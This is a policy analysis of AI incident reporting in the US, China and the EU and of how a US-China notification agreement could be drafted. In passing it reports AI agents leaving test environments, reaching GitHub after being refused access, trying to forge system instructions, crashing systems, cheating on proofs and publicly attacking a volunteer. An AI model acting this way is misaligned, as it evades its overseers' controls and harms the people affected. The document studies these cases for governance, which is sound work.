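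The public learns little directly from California's system. The law exempts individual reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary with the names removed. The office may pass reports to the federal government after weighing trade secrets and security, but it doesn't have to. A report could therefore never reach the federal officials who would have to notify Beijing.

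New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to about 72 hours and sends reports to a new office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also has a measure, SB 315. With each additional state, another office may hold a report that the federal government lacks, and none of these offices conducts foreign policy.

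Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that the Trump administration's framework for advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that models cause before release. The White House planned to keep the framework itself secret. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body that Trump had announced that week, said that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm.

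The force described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no enforcement mechanism or penalty, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). It also had no procedure yet. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a few days after making the demand, the force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design one. On 4 November, Michael was still promising to publish a list of the laws that apply to AI laboratories "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. So for at least the first month, a company that ignored the demand could not have known which law, if any, it was breaking.

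Companies also have reason to be wary of reporting to the task force, because its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court over unfair practices. The director of national intelligence also helps to lead it, according to CBS News. The force seems to have noticed the problem. In November it urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's site. It is also due to recommend improvements to how companies report breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* reports that it has 120 days to do so, which puts the deadline around the end of January 2027.

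The most careful American definitions are in voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on 16 October. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the terms. In an "SI control incident", one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an outsider hijacks an agent with a malicious prompt, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they class the event as an ordinary cyberattack and not a control incident.

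Some federal oversight also depends on companies' promises. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, companies that signed the White House accord in September have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and the independent committee that will judge whether they keep the accord is to meet by 31 January 2027. The auditors could provide a second source of information about incidents inside each company, but it is unclear whether they will tell the government what they find.

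### The route in China

China's main duty to report incidents comes from cybersecurity law. The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since November 2025, apply to anyone who runs a network or provides services through one in China. An operator of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident to its sector's authority and the police within an hour. Most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace regulator. Under the grading guide, serious incidents include a leak of more than a million people's personal data or a direct loss of more than five million yuan. An operator that hides an incident faces heavier punishment if serious harm follows. Operators that took sensible precautions and reported promptly can expect leniency.

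On paper, the Chinese state therefore learns of incidents much sooner than California does, with a reporting deadline of four hours rather than 15 days. If an AI incident brought down a Chinese hospital network, the Chinese government would have trouble claiming a week later that nobody had told it. The US federal government could make that claim more plausibly about an American incident, since the companies involved may not have had to report it to anyone, or only to California.

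But the Chinese measures were not written for AI and apply when a network is damaged, while the voluntary American definition covers misbehavior by an AI agent. If an agent in a Hangzhou laboratory left its test environment and copied itself to a rented server, but engineers stopped it before it did any damage, that would be a control incident under the American definition and probably not an incident under the Chinese measures. If a criminal hijacked a company's AI agent and used it to shut down a port in Ningbo, the port would have to report within the hour, but the American definition would not count this as a control incident. The two governments would therefore have different lists of incidents even if each applied its own rules faithfully.

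Colville points out that the measures do not require anyone to tell the public, and other rules restrict what companies may publish. A 2021 regulation on software vulnerabilities requires the makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. It also forbids giving details of an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory whose agent escaped through such a flaw could therefore break the law by warning foreign companies that use the same software. The prohibition does not bind the state, which could pass the warning on, but the measures do not require it to.

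Colville describes the case of Z.ai, a Beijing developer that published a ledger of software vulnerabilities found by its model GLM-5.3 and said that every item was already public. Z.ai later removed the ledger from its website, where it now says that future findings will appear through state databases. Colville infers that even a laboratory that wants to publish depends on the government's consent. The company may have had other reasons for removing the ledger, but the outcome for foreign readers is the same.

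China's AI-specific rules focus more on preventing loss of control than on reporting it. The AI Safety Governance Framework, issued under the cyberspace regulator's guidance, first named the danger in 2024, warning that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 edition added the principle of "preventing loss of control", according to Outlook India. The latest edition, from September 2026, covers models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators or conceal their abilities. It still imposes no mandatory duties linked to what a model can do, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by the Indian Express. The binding reporting deadlines come from the network measures, not from this guidance, although the Geneva Centre for Security Policy wrote in July that China's frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents.

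A policy that China's cyberspace regulator issued in May 2026 with the economic planner and the industry ministry comes closer. In it, they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and ask developers of AI agents to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India. The final text has not been published, so it is unclear whether it will include a duty to report incidents. If it does, China could have a binding national rule for incidents with AI agents before the United States does.

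### The European duty, and the rules side by side

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that sell in Europe, wherever they are based. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay" or face fines. For high-risk systems, a separate article sets a normal deadline of 15 days, with shorter deadlines for the most serious harm. An American or Chinese company could therefore have to tell the EU about an incident that its own government never hears about.

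| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Yearly anonymous summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Office in the state financial regulator | About 72 hours, from January 2027 | A yearly report |
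| US federal demand, October 2026 | AI companies | Federal officials | "Immediately" | Nothing announced |
| China, 2025 measures | Operators of networks | Sector authority, police or cyberspace regulator | One hour or four hours | No duty to publish |
| EU, AI Act | Providers of the most capable models | European AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No general duty to publish |

None of these rules requires anyone to report a US incident to Beijing or a Chinese incident to Washington. Whether to do so is a political decision in each case, and the September agreement has not yet replaced that with a set procedure.

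### What researchers have measured

No researcher has counted how many AI incidents each country has and how many become public. The available measurements instead cover what companies publish about tests, what their engineers admit in papers, and which countries have reporting rules.

SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, the researchers looked for a specific safety result for a named model, such as its resistance to jailbreaks or its tendency to produce harmful text, and did not count general statements that the company had tested the model. They found such a result for 31 releases (3.6 per cent), only 9 of which had one published by launch day. They found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure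 but no result that the researchers could match to the model.

These figures are low enough to show a habit of not publishing, but they are weaker evidence of a difference between China and America than they seem. SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American companies, whose rate could be 10 per cent or 60. Leading American developers do publish safety reports for some major models. But a count of releases gives a small variant the same weight as a flagship, and the nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, 857 in total. The period also begins in 2021, before such reports were common anywhere. A company can also test in private, and a published test result is not an incident report. It is more telling that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers together.

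The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from a non-profit group that campaigns on AI risk, compares companies in both countries. It put three companies well ahead and grouped the American firms xAI and Meta in the next tier with Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. All five had major gaps in their risk assessment disclosures and whistleblower protection policies. American openness therefore comes largely from a few companies. If xAI had an incident with no victim to complain, the public's chance of hearing about it might be closer to that for a Chinese company than for Anthropic.

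Colville comes closest to measuring incidents, by reading the technical papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026 about their own agents. Moonshot reported that its model Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during early testing. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek described agents that used the network access their test environments allowed to look for answers outside, including on the code-sharing site GitHub. DeepSeek admitted the most, reporting that its model reached GitHub by another channel after being refused access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. MiniMax openly described models that cheat on mathematical proofs but did not mention escapes.

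None of the papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or caused an incident in an outsider's systems. Colville adds that no independent evaluator has produced evidence of such an incident during training or testing. However, Reuters, as relayed by Outlook India, reported researchers' finding that Kimi K3 had bypassed a British government test environment, and Moonshot did not answer its questions. Both accounts could be right if that environment was not properly secured. In any case, papers are a poor way to find incidents, because their authors choose what to include, face no deadline, and may have superiors who prefer to leave incidents out. Colville expects the papers to stay useful but warns against treating them as an incident-reporting system.

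Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a project for the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, that assessed 24 countries, including China and the United States (*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, 2026). Only 6 had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and only 7 had them for cross-border notification and joint exercises.

To qualify on reporting, a country needed an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to use it and a published record, since 2024, of an authority receiving or handling a particular incident. A government that received reports but kept them all secret would have failed. General cybersecurity rules did not count, so China's 2025 measures would not have helped it, but a state law such as California's could help the United States. France, Germany and Italy each got credit for the same EU law. The researchers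 recorded "No" whenever they found no evidence, and warned that an arrangement could exist without their finding it. They did not score or rank countries overall.

The figure of 7 for cross-border notification is easy to misread, because a country could do well under that heading without ever having told another government about an AI incident. The researchers looked for membership of networks of emergency response teams, information-sharing arrangements that cover AI, joint safety notices and multinational exercises.

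Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, and excluded the United States and China. They define a working duty to report as having four parts: a body to report to, an event that triggers the report, a time limit and a consequence for failing to report. On serious incidents they recorded 27 operative provisions and 78 confirmed absences, which are places in the law where they looked for a duty and confirmed there was none. Eight jurisdictions, including Canada and Switzerland, had no duty at all, and France and Germany had none beyond EU law.

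Only 3 of the 27 provisions had both a time limit and a consequence: two European provisions and a rule for Brazil's courts. Nineteen stated no consequence. No binding provision covered near misses, and none outside the EU required a model's developer to report. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the number of reports made under such provisions cannot measure how many serious incidents have occurred. The map also shows that few third countries could act as witnesses for a US-China agreement. If an American AI agent damaged a company in Toronto, Canadian law would not require anyone to report it, so neither Washington nor Beijing could learn of it from an official record.

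### How the comparison looks from Beijing

A Chinese official could fairly object that this comparison leaves out access to the models themselves. Many Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download, inspect and run them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Baidu, once committed to closed models, joined DeepSeek and Alibaba in doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models closed. An American agency can check on its own computers whether Kimi K3 will leave a test environment, while a Chinese agency with the same question about Claude depends on whatever access and information Anthropic allows. According to Outlook India, investigators of the Hugging Face breach used a Chinese open-weight model because the restricted American ones proved less useful.

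When a developer publishes a model's weights, other countries can test how the model tends to behave, but they can't learn from the weights what it did inside the developer's network, because that is recorded in the developer's logs. Open weights also make some incidents harder to report, since anyone can modify a downloaded model and the original developer may never learn of the result. Still, if the purpose of reporting is to know which dangers to prepare for, published weights give other countries some of that information in advance.

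The American record is also less orderly than its volume suggests. Much of it depends on a company's goodwill or on a victim who speaks first. Hugging Face publicly disclosed its breach before OpenAI gave its own account. One of Anthropic's visa applications dated from May, and the State Department heard about it in October. The Institute for Law & AI argues for mandatory reporting on the grounds that companies know far more than the government about their systems and may be reluctant to disclose their worst events. A company that discloses incidents voluntarily can also stop after a change of management or a bad quarter.

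China's state-backed AI testing is more regular than outsiders often assume. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 with the help of an industry alliance. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says the benchmark clearly stands out among three Chinese evaluations for its regular updates. The benchmark's reports describe weaknesses in Chinese models, so China is not completely secretive, but these are test findings rather than incidents.

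Neither country is known to regularly publish its military AI incidents, and the measurements here cover only civilian AI. The World Internet Conference study excluded military uses, and Schwab and colleagues excluded defence and national security. The best-known comparison of openness therefore covers only the part of AI where the United States is most open.

Chinese scholars have been more critical of secrecy than the official position might suggest. Zeng Yi co-led the World Internet Conference study and directs a Beijing institute for AI safety. On 30 September he warned in *Study Times*, a newspaper published by the Communist Party's Central Party School, that an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl is only a matter of time if the world goes on putting competition ahead of governance and continues to "cover up problems with information silos" (Colville's translation). He addressed the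 world in general and did not accuse China, but the newspaper is written for Chinese officials.

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposed a way to communicate about major AI incidents, about two weeks before Bessent did. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, suggested starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. She also identified an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who understand an incident work in companies and universities while the government has the power to handle a national crisis. This gap helps explain why four-hour deadlines may not produce a usable notification, because the official who receives the report may be unable to judge it. Xiao attributed much of the remaining difficulty to politics. She criticised Washington for pairing talk of shared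 risks with new sanctions and Beijing for not setting out an agenda of its own, and she wanted researchers to be able to speak frankly without risking their careers or their next visa.

### What unequal openness does to an agreement

Suppose the United States and China each have 12 serious, notifiable incidents in one year. Companies, victims and journalists make public 10 of the American incidents and 1 of the Chinese. These numbers are invented, and the real shares could be closer together or further apart.

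| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the year | 12 | 12 |
| Public without any notification | 10 | 1 |
| Known only at home | 2 | 11 |

If both governments notify each other of every incident, Beijing learns of 2 that it could not have read about, and Washington learns of 11. The same duty would therefore make China disclose more. When Washington reports one of its other 10 incidents, it may add technical detail or notify Beijing a few days before the news, but it admits nothing that would not soon be public. Almost every Chinese report would be a new admission. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably object to giving up 11 secrets in return for 2 and ask for something else to make up the difference, perhaps the relaxation of chip controls that Greer kept out of the talks.

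Unequal openness also changes what each government would do if left to itself. In the earlier example, reporting an incident leaves a government 8 units worse off, while concealing one and being discovered leaves it 30 units worse off. If both governments have the same motives and each estimates the chance of discovery from how often its own incidents become public, they make different choices even though neither is more honest than the other. Washington puts the chance at 10 in 12, so silence has an expected loss of 25 units and it reports. Beijing puts the chance at 1 in 12, so silence has an expected loss of 2.5 units and it says nothing. The possibility of discovery by American intelligence would raise Beijing's estimate, but the estimate would have to rise from 8 per cent to above 27 per cent before Beijing chose to report.

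An observer who sees only public incidents counts 10 American ones and 1 Chinese one. If he treats these counts as a record of safety, American laboratories look ten times as accident-prone as Chinese ones, although in the example they are equally so. He could correct the Chinese count by dividing it by the share of China's incidents that become public. That share is one-twelfth in the example, which gives a total of 12, but he does not know it. If China disclosed everything, the total would be 1, and if it disclosed half, the total would be 2. By disclosing more, the United States has shown that it had at least 10 incidents, whereas the public record shows only that China had at least 1.

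People are likely to mistake a country's silence about accidents for a lack of accidents. In the laboratory game of Jin and colleagues, many players were not suspicious enough of silence, and newspaper readers looking at a list of American accidents have less reason to think about it than those players did. Chinese officials could cite the list as evidence of American recklessness, and American companies could cite it to their own government as a reason to publish less. Voluntary disclosure is the easiest kind to withdraw, and the companies that disclose most would be the first to look bad in the comparison.

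The worst damage comes if the governments start to match each other's numbers. Officials managing a reciprocal agreement will be tempted to do this, because the number of notifications is the one thing both sides can see. Suppose each country has 12 incidents every year, and in the first year Washington sends 10 notifications and Beijing sends 1. Congress asks why America is reporting ten times as often, and in the second year Washington sends 1. Beijing has no reason to send more than it receives, so it also sends 1. In the third year a Chinese ministry decides in good faith that its only candidate fell just short of the trigger, and sends nothing. In the fourth year Washington sends nothing. If each government refuses to send more than it received the year before, the number can fall but never rise, and after one empty year on either side the channel stays empty.

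If Washington matched Beijing's silence on the channel, newspapers would still cover the 10 American incidents at first. Beijing would read about them without the explanation from Washington that might keep an accident from looking like an attack. If the government then pressed companies to keep quiet in public as well, the public record would shrink for American legislators and allies as well as for Beijing.

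The figure of 10 in 12 may also overstate how open the United States is, because disclosed incidents are not a random sample. Companies and their victims tend to reveal breaches of commercial and civilian systems, while the 2 incidents that stay hidden in the example are more likely to come from a weapons programme or an intelligence agency. If those 2 are the gravest of the 12, the United States has been open only about its lesser accidents. China's complaint that it is trading its secrets for old news would then be weaker, because notifications of those 2 would matter more than the 10 public disclosures.

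## Writing a reporting duty that covers silence

When two governments haven't written down what they owe each other, each can cut its reporting to match the other's until neither reports anything. With a written duty, a year without reports from Beijing would be either compliance or a breach, and Washington could judge it against the duty instead of its own count. Governments have written such duties for nuclear reactors, epidemics, aircraft, warships and biological weapons. A duty for AI could borrow from all of these, though none fits without changes.

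### Civilian systems only, or military ones too

Five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), covers fuel plants, waste sites, the transport of nuclear material and any nuclear reactor "wherever located", which is broad enough to include one on a submarine. It does not list nuclear weapons. States "may notify" one another of accidents it does not list, so a government that keeps quiet about a damaged warhead does not breach the convention. China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States declared that they were ready to report such accidents voluntarily.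 Egypt cited their declarations when it ratified the convention, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Washington and Moscow had already accepted a binding duty for weapons in the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971). Each side must immediately notify the other of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. It must also do so if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create the same risk. The two governments could probably accept this duty for their most secret systems because so few events would trigger it, and a government that stayed silent about one of them risked being attacked by mistake.

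Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, have recommended both approaches for AI. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh wanted civilian agencies to run the channel, because a political quarrel is more likely to shut down a military one. They limited it to shared risks such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors, and left clear attacks by one state on the other to different channels. Later, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren proposed a standing dialogue with civilian and military subgroups. They modelled it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces hold regular talks on safety at sea. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*,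 Miotto also favours including military AI, and would adapt the transparency rules that European and North American states already apply to their armed forces.

A civilian-only agreement is easier to reach, but it lets each government relabel an embarrassing incident as military afterwards. If an agent escapes from a laboratory that sells to the defence ministry, the government can declare it a military system that same day. The drafter can avoid this by basing the duty's scope on where an incident's effects fall and allowing military notices to contain less. An agent in a foreign hospital's network must then be reported whoever owns it, and a ministry can protect a secret by limiting the notice to what the hospital needs.

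### What sets off the duty

A trigger such as Bessent's "serious incident" lets the government that would have to admit the incident decide whether it qualifies. The 1986 nuclear accident convention is stricter, requiring a state to give notice when a release of radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, in a way that could affect another state's safety. The word "may" removes the excuse of waiting for proof. But the convention doesn't require notice of accidents whose effects stay within one country. An AI version would cover the hospital incident but not the agent that nearly got out of a laboratory.

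The International Health Regulations use a list and a test to determine which outbreaks countries must report to the World Health Organization. A country must report even one case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. For other events, officials answer four questions: whether the public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must report the event if at least two answers are yes. Officials still use judgement, but another government can ask how they answered each question.

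Numerical thresholds look more objective, but what gets reported depends almost entirely on the numbers chosen. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy memo, would have governments report an incident that kills or seriously harms more than one person, costs more than 200,000 dollars, or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. An attack that cost a clinic 250,000 dollars would qualify, though California's definition of a catastrophic risk uses a figure of one billion dollars, 4,000 times as much. Elmgren and Koh set a high bar in words, requiring that an AI incident endanger life or property in a way that needs an urgent, large-scale response. The Medicare breach would meet neither proposal's test unless the statistics service counted as critical infrastructure.

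Ideally a drafter would test a trigger on real events before anyone signs the agreement. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, did this with the escalation rules that exclude military AI. Under these rules, an assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the event and whether the event is in scope. Three kinds of event then go straight to international escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. For anything else, the assessor groups the event with any earlier incidents that share its root cause, rates the harm on a five-level scale, and asks whether containing it needs other countries and whether the damage is permanent. A near miss that reveals a flaw other developers may share gets an alert, which is a lower grade than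 escalation.

The rules escalated five of the ten incidents, produced alerts for two and discarded three. They worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent, but their failures are more useful to someone drafting a reporting duty.

- Police in India stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, so the rules discarded the case at the first gate. Governments seldom know the cause of anything in its first days, and a duty that waits for a confirmed cause will start late.
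- Thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. No single image was severe enough to escalate. The assessors escalated the case only by grouping the images, and even then it did not reach level 4 in any one category of harm against the scale's quantified descriptions. A different team might have left it out.
- An AI agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. It earned an alert. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model underneath, so no government could have known that the incident was its own to report.
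- No developer's data revealed a group of Russian influence campaigns. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors found them.

The same team wrote the rules, chose the incidents and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently. Still, negotiators can easily fix a mistake that a test this small can find. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that officials under time pressure cannot apply some legal tests, such as whether an event infringes obligations that protect fundamental rights. They recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance.

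### When the clock starts, and what the first message contains

The 1971 agreement requires notice "immediately" and the 1986 convention "forthwith", but neither gives a number of hours. The health regulations that countries adopted in 2024 (reproduced by the Council of the EU) require a country to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event. Article 6 sets no time limit on the assessment itself. During the negotiations, the United States, India, New Zealand, Russia and Malaysia all proposed a limit of 48 hours from the moment the national contact office receives the information (WHO, 2023), but the adopted article does not include it.

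Suppose an agent enters a foreign network on 1 March. Its developer notices on 4 March and tells the government on 5 March, and officials finish assessing the event on 20 March.

| Rule | Latest date for notice |
|---|---|
| 48 hours after the incident, as the policy memo proposes | 3 March, before anyone knows |
| 48 hours after any government agency learns of it | 7 March |
| 24 hours after the assessment ends | 21 March |

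The middle rule is the only one of the three that a government could either comply with or violate. It should cover any agency, because a rule that applied only once the foreign ministry knew of an incident would reward a regulator for not telling the ministry. It also needs a domestic reporting deadline. In this example, under California's 15-day limit, the state government might not learn of the incident until 19 March, and the federal government might not learn of it at all.

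The line must also be fast enough to meet the deadline. The Defense Telephone Link between Washington and Beijing needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Elmgren and Koh, whereas the 1986 convention requires contact points to be available continuously. Finding the right office for AI is harder. In the United States, no single institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or talks with other governments about AI risk, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), and China has a similar problem with a different structure.

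Short deadlines are tolerable if the first message can be incomplete. The 1986 convention handles this well by requiring a state to send the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility, the assumed or established cause and the likely development, all only as far as it knows them, and to add to this at intervals until the emergency ends. The policy memo proposes that governments send a model card, a developer's summary of what its model can do and how it behaves. That would be useful to a rival but of little use to a hospital under attack. A first notice should contain information the victim can act on: which network is involved, since when, how to recognise the system, whether it is still running and how to stop it.

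### Near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents and teach engineers many of the same lessons with less harm. In aviation, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the rules for accident investigation, also covers serious near misses. There are strong reasons to hesitate before extending an AI reporting duty to them. A near miss usually stays inside one company, so reporting it tells a rival something it would never have found out, and large laboratories may have so many that officials stop reading the reports.

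A drafter can therefore leave near misses out of the urgent duty and have technical staff exchange summaries a few times a year, covering what kind of safeguard failed and what caught the agent. These summaries would also provide the regular non-emergency exchanges that Elmgren and Koh want so that the line works when someone needs it. The summaries will be selective, so neither side should treat them as a count of near misses.

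### Protection from blame, and who may see a notice

Investigations under Annex 13 aim only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer may send representatives. The Open Skies Treaty let its members, including military rivals, fly unarmed surveillance flights over one another. It applied the annex to accidents on those flights and gave the observing country a part in the investigation, according to Raynova (2016) in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*.

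Annex 13 does not stop a prosecutor from opening a separate case with separate evidence. An AI agreement could draw the same line by barring a government from using a notice as grounds for sanctions, export controls or a lawsuit, while leaving it free to act on what it learned elsewhere. But a notice also tells officials where to look. Commerce officials who read that a certain company's agent caused a breach can find the same fact in the victim's logs a week later and claim to have discovered it independently. Negotiators can reduce this risk by requiring the receiving government to show that it had its evidence before the notice arrived, or got it from people who never saw the notice. No court would enforce this requirement, but it would at least let an injured government say precisely what the other did wrong. Protection should end when a government knowingly conceals an incident, since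 otherwise the clause would protect the concealment it is meant to prevent.

The 1986 convention lets anyone use the information a state shares unless the sender supplies it in confidence. The policy memo favors confidential reports, because companies and officials will report less if they expect to read about themselves in the press. But an agent loose in an American and a Chinese network may also be in a Canadian one, and a fully confidential notice would leave Canada unwarned. Dividing the notice into two parts would resolve most of this conflict. Any victim could receive the fix and the technical signs that identify the system, while the company's name and the cause of the failure would stay with the two governments.

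### Signing that there was nothing to report

A nil report is a regular signed and dated statement that no notifiable incident occurred in a period. It takes the place of silence when there is nothing to report.

The nearest precedent is the yearly declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention, in which countries describe their high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks and other relevant activities. A country can record that it has nothing to declare, which distinguishes it from a country that sent no form. CBW Events (2025), which reports on the treaty's meetings, counted 106 returns in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 101 by August 2025. The convention has nearly 190 parties, so about four in ten did not take part even in the best of those years. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, conclude that low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy,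 scant analysis and restricted access have limited the declarations' value. An official told a United Nations briefing in August 2025 that countries had not changed the forms since 2011.

Between two governments, low participation is less of a problem, because a missing return is obvious the day after it is due. Accuracy is still a problem, because a bare "nothing to report" is one of Fearon's costless announcements, which a government can make just as easily when it is false. The return becomes more informative if the signatory has to list which agencies and companies it asked, how many replied, and which it could not reach. An honest ministry can easily supply this, and one that prefers not to know about incidents has to either ask or state in writing that it did not.

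A return of this kind makes it harder to plead ignorance. In the earlier example, a plea of ignorance that worked half the time raised the threshold for reporting to 53 per cent. If a signed account of the government's inquiries cut that success rate to a quarter, the threshold would drop to about 36 per cent. This holds only if the other side reads the returns and sometimes finds out the truth.

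Signing a quarterly return can become a routine that nobody thinks about, and an official who signs in good faith may be blamed for a company's lie. The form should therefore allow the answer "not known" as well as "none", and officials who sign honestly should be protected.

### Asking about an event the other side has not reported

Under one article of the 1986 convention, an affected state may ask for more information and should get a prompt reply, but only from a state that is already providing information about an accident. A government that has said nothing has no duty to answer under that article. The 1971 agreement goes further by letting either side request information about an unexplained nuclear incident, but it neither obliges the other side to reply nor sets a deadline.

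After SARS, governments gave the WHO stronger powers in the 2005 International Health Regulations. The WHO may take account of unofficial reports, such as those from doctors or journalists, and ask the country concerned to verify them. The country has 24 hours to send a first reply or an acknowledgement. If it refuses the WHO's offer to help assess the danger and the risk is great enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries, so silence may not keep the event hidden. The WHO must tell the country what it has heard, and may protect the source's identity only where that is justified.

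The United States and China have no such body between them. The nearest equivalent among rivals is the Vienna Document, whose members may ask one another about unusual military activity. According to Raynova, a reply is due within 48 hours, and a state that is not satisfied with it may request a meeting within a further 48 hours. Because the reply has a deadline, a failure to answer can at least be recorded with a date.

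A government that asks a precise question also reveals what its sensors can see, and a vague question wastes everybody's time. Intelligence services will often prefer to keep quiet and go on watching. The clause should therefore require little from the asker, perhaps a date, a place and whatever traces it is willing to share, and accept that some questions will never be asked. It should also rule out speculative questions, because a government that could demand an account of any laboratory it was curious about would in effect have an inspection right, and the other side would not sign.

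Once the question has reached the right people, somebody has to act on it, and the 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities has a rule for this that fits AI agents well. The rule covers interference with command networks, which the text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1990) defines as actions that hamper, interrupt or limit the signals and systems that control a side's forces. A side that detects interference may tell the other, and if the other finds that its own activities are the cause, it must quickly stop them, whether or not it admits intent.

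### The dispute over a voluntary channel

Elmgren and Koh want their channel to be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. It would have three tiers, based on an industry body's distinction between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them, and would exclude attribution and intelligence. They argue that a channel that gives neither side an advantage is harder to use as leverage in other negotiations, that it needs few resources, and that waiting until both countries have good domestic reporting may take too long. Others see the same obstacles to anything stronger. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts have turned into exchanges of grievances or broken down over unrelated issues. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports reciprocal exchange on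 incident reporting but says that China would not accept compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone.

The opposing case is that reporting should be mandatory because companies have the information first. Gomez and colleagues and the Institute for Law & AI both argue this about companies, and the argument applies to governments too. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the September dialogue to produce agreed definitions of urgent safety concerns and shared research, as well as open a line of communication. The biological declarations also show the risk of starting weak and planning to add checks later. They began in the 1980s, and the treaty still has no verification system. CBW Events (2026) reported that the current talks on strengthening the treaty had used 50 working days on substance and had 10 left.

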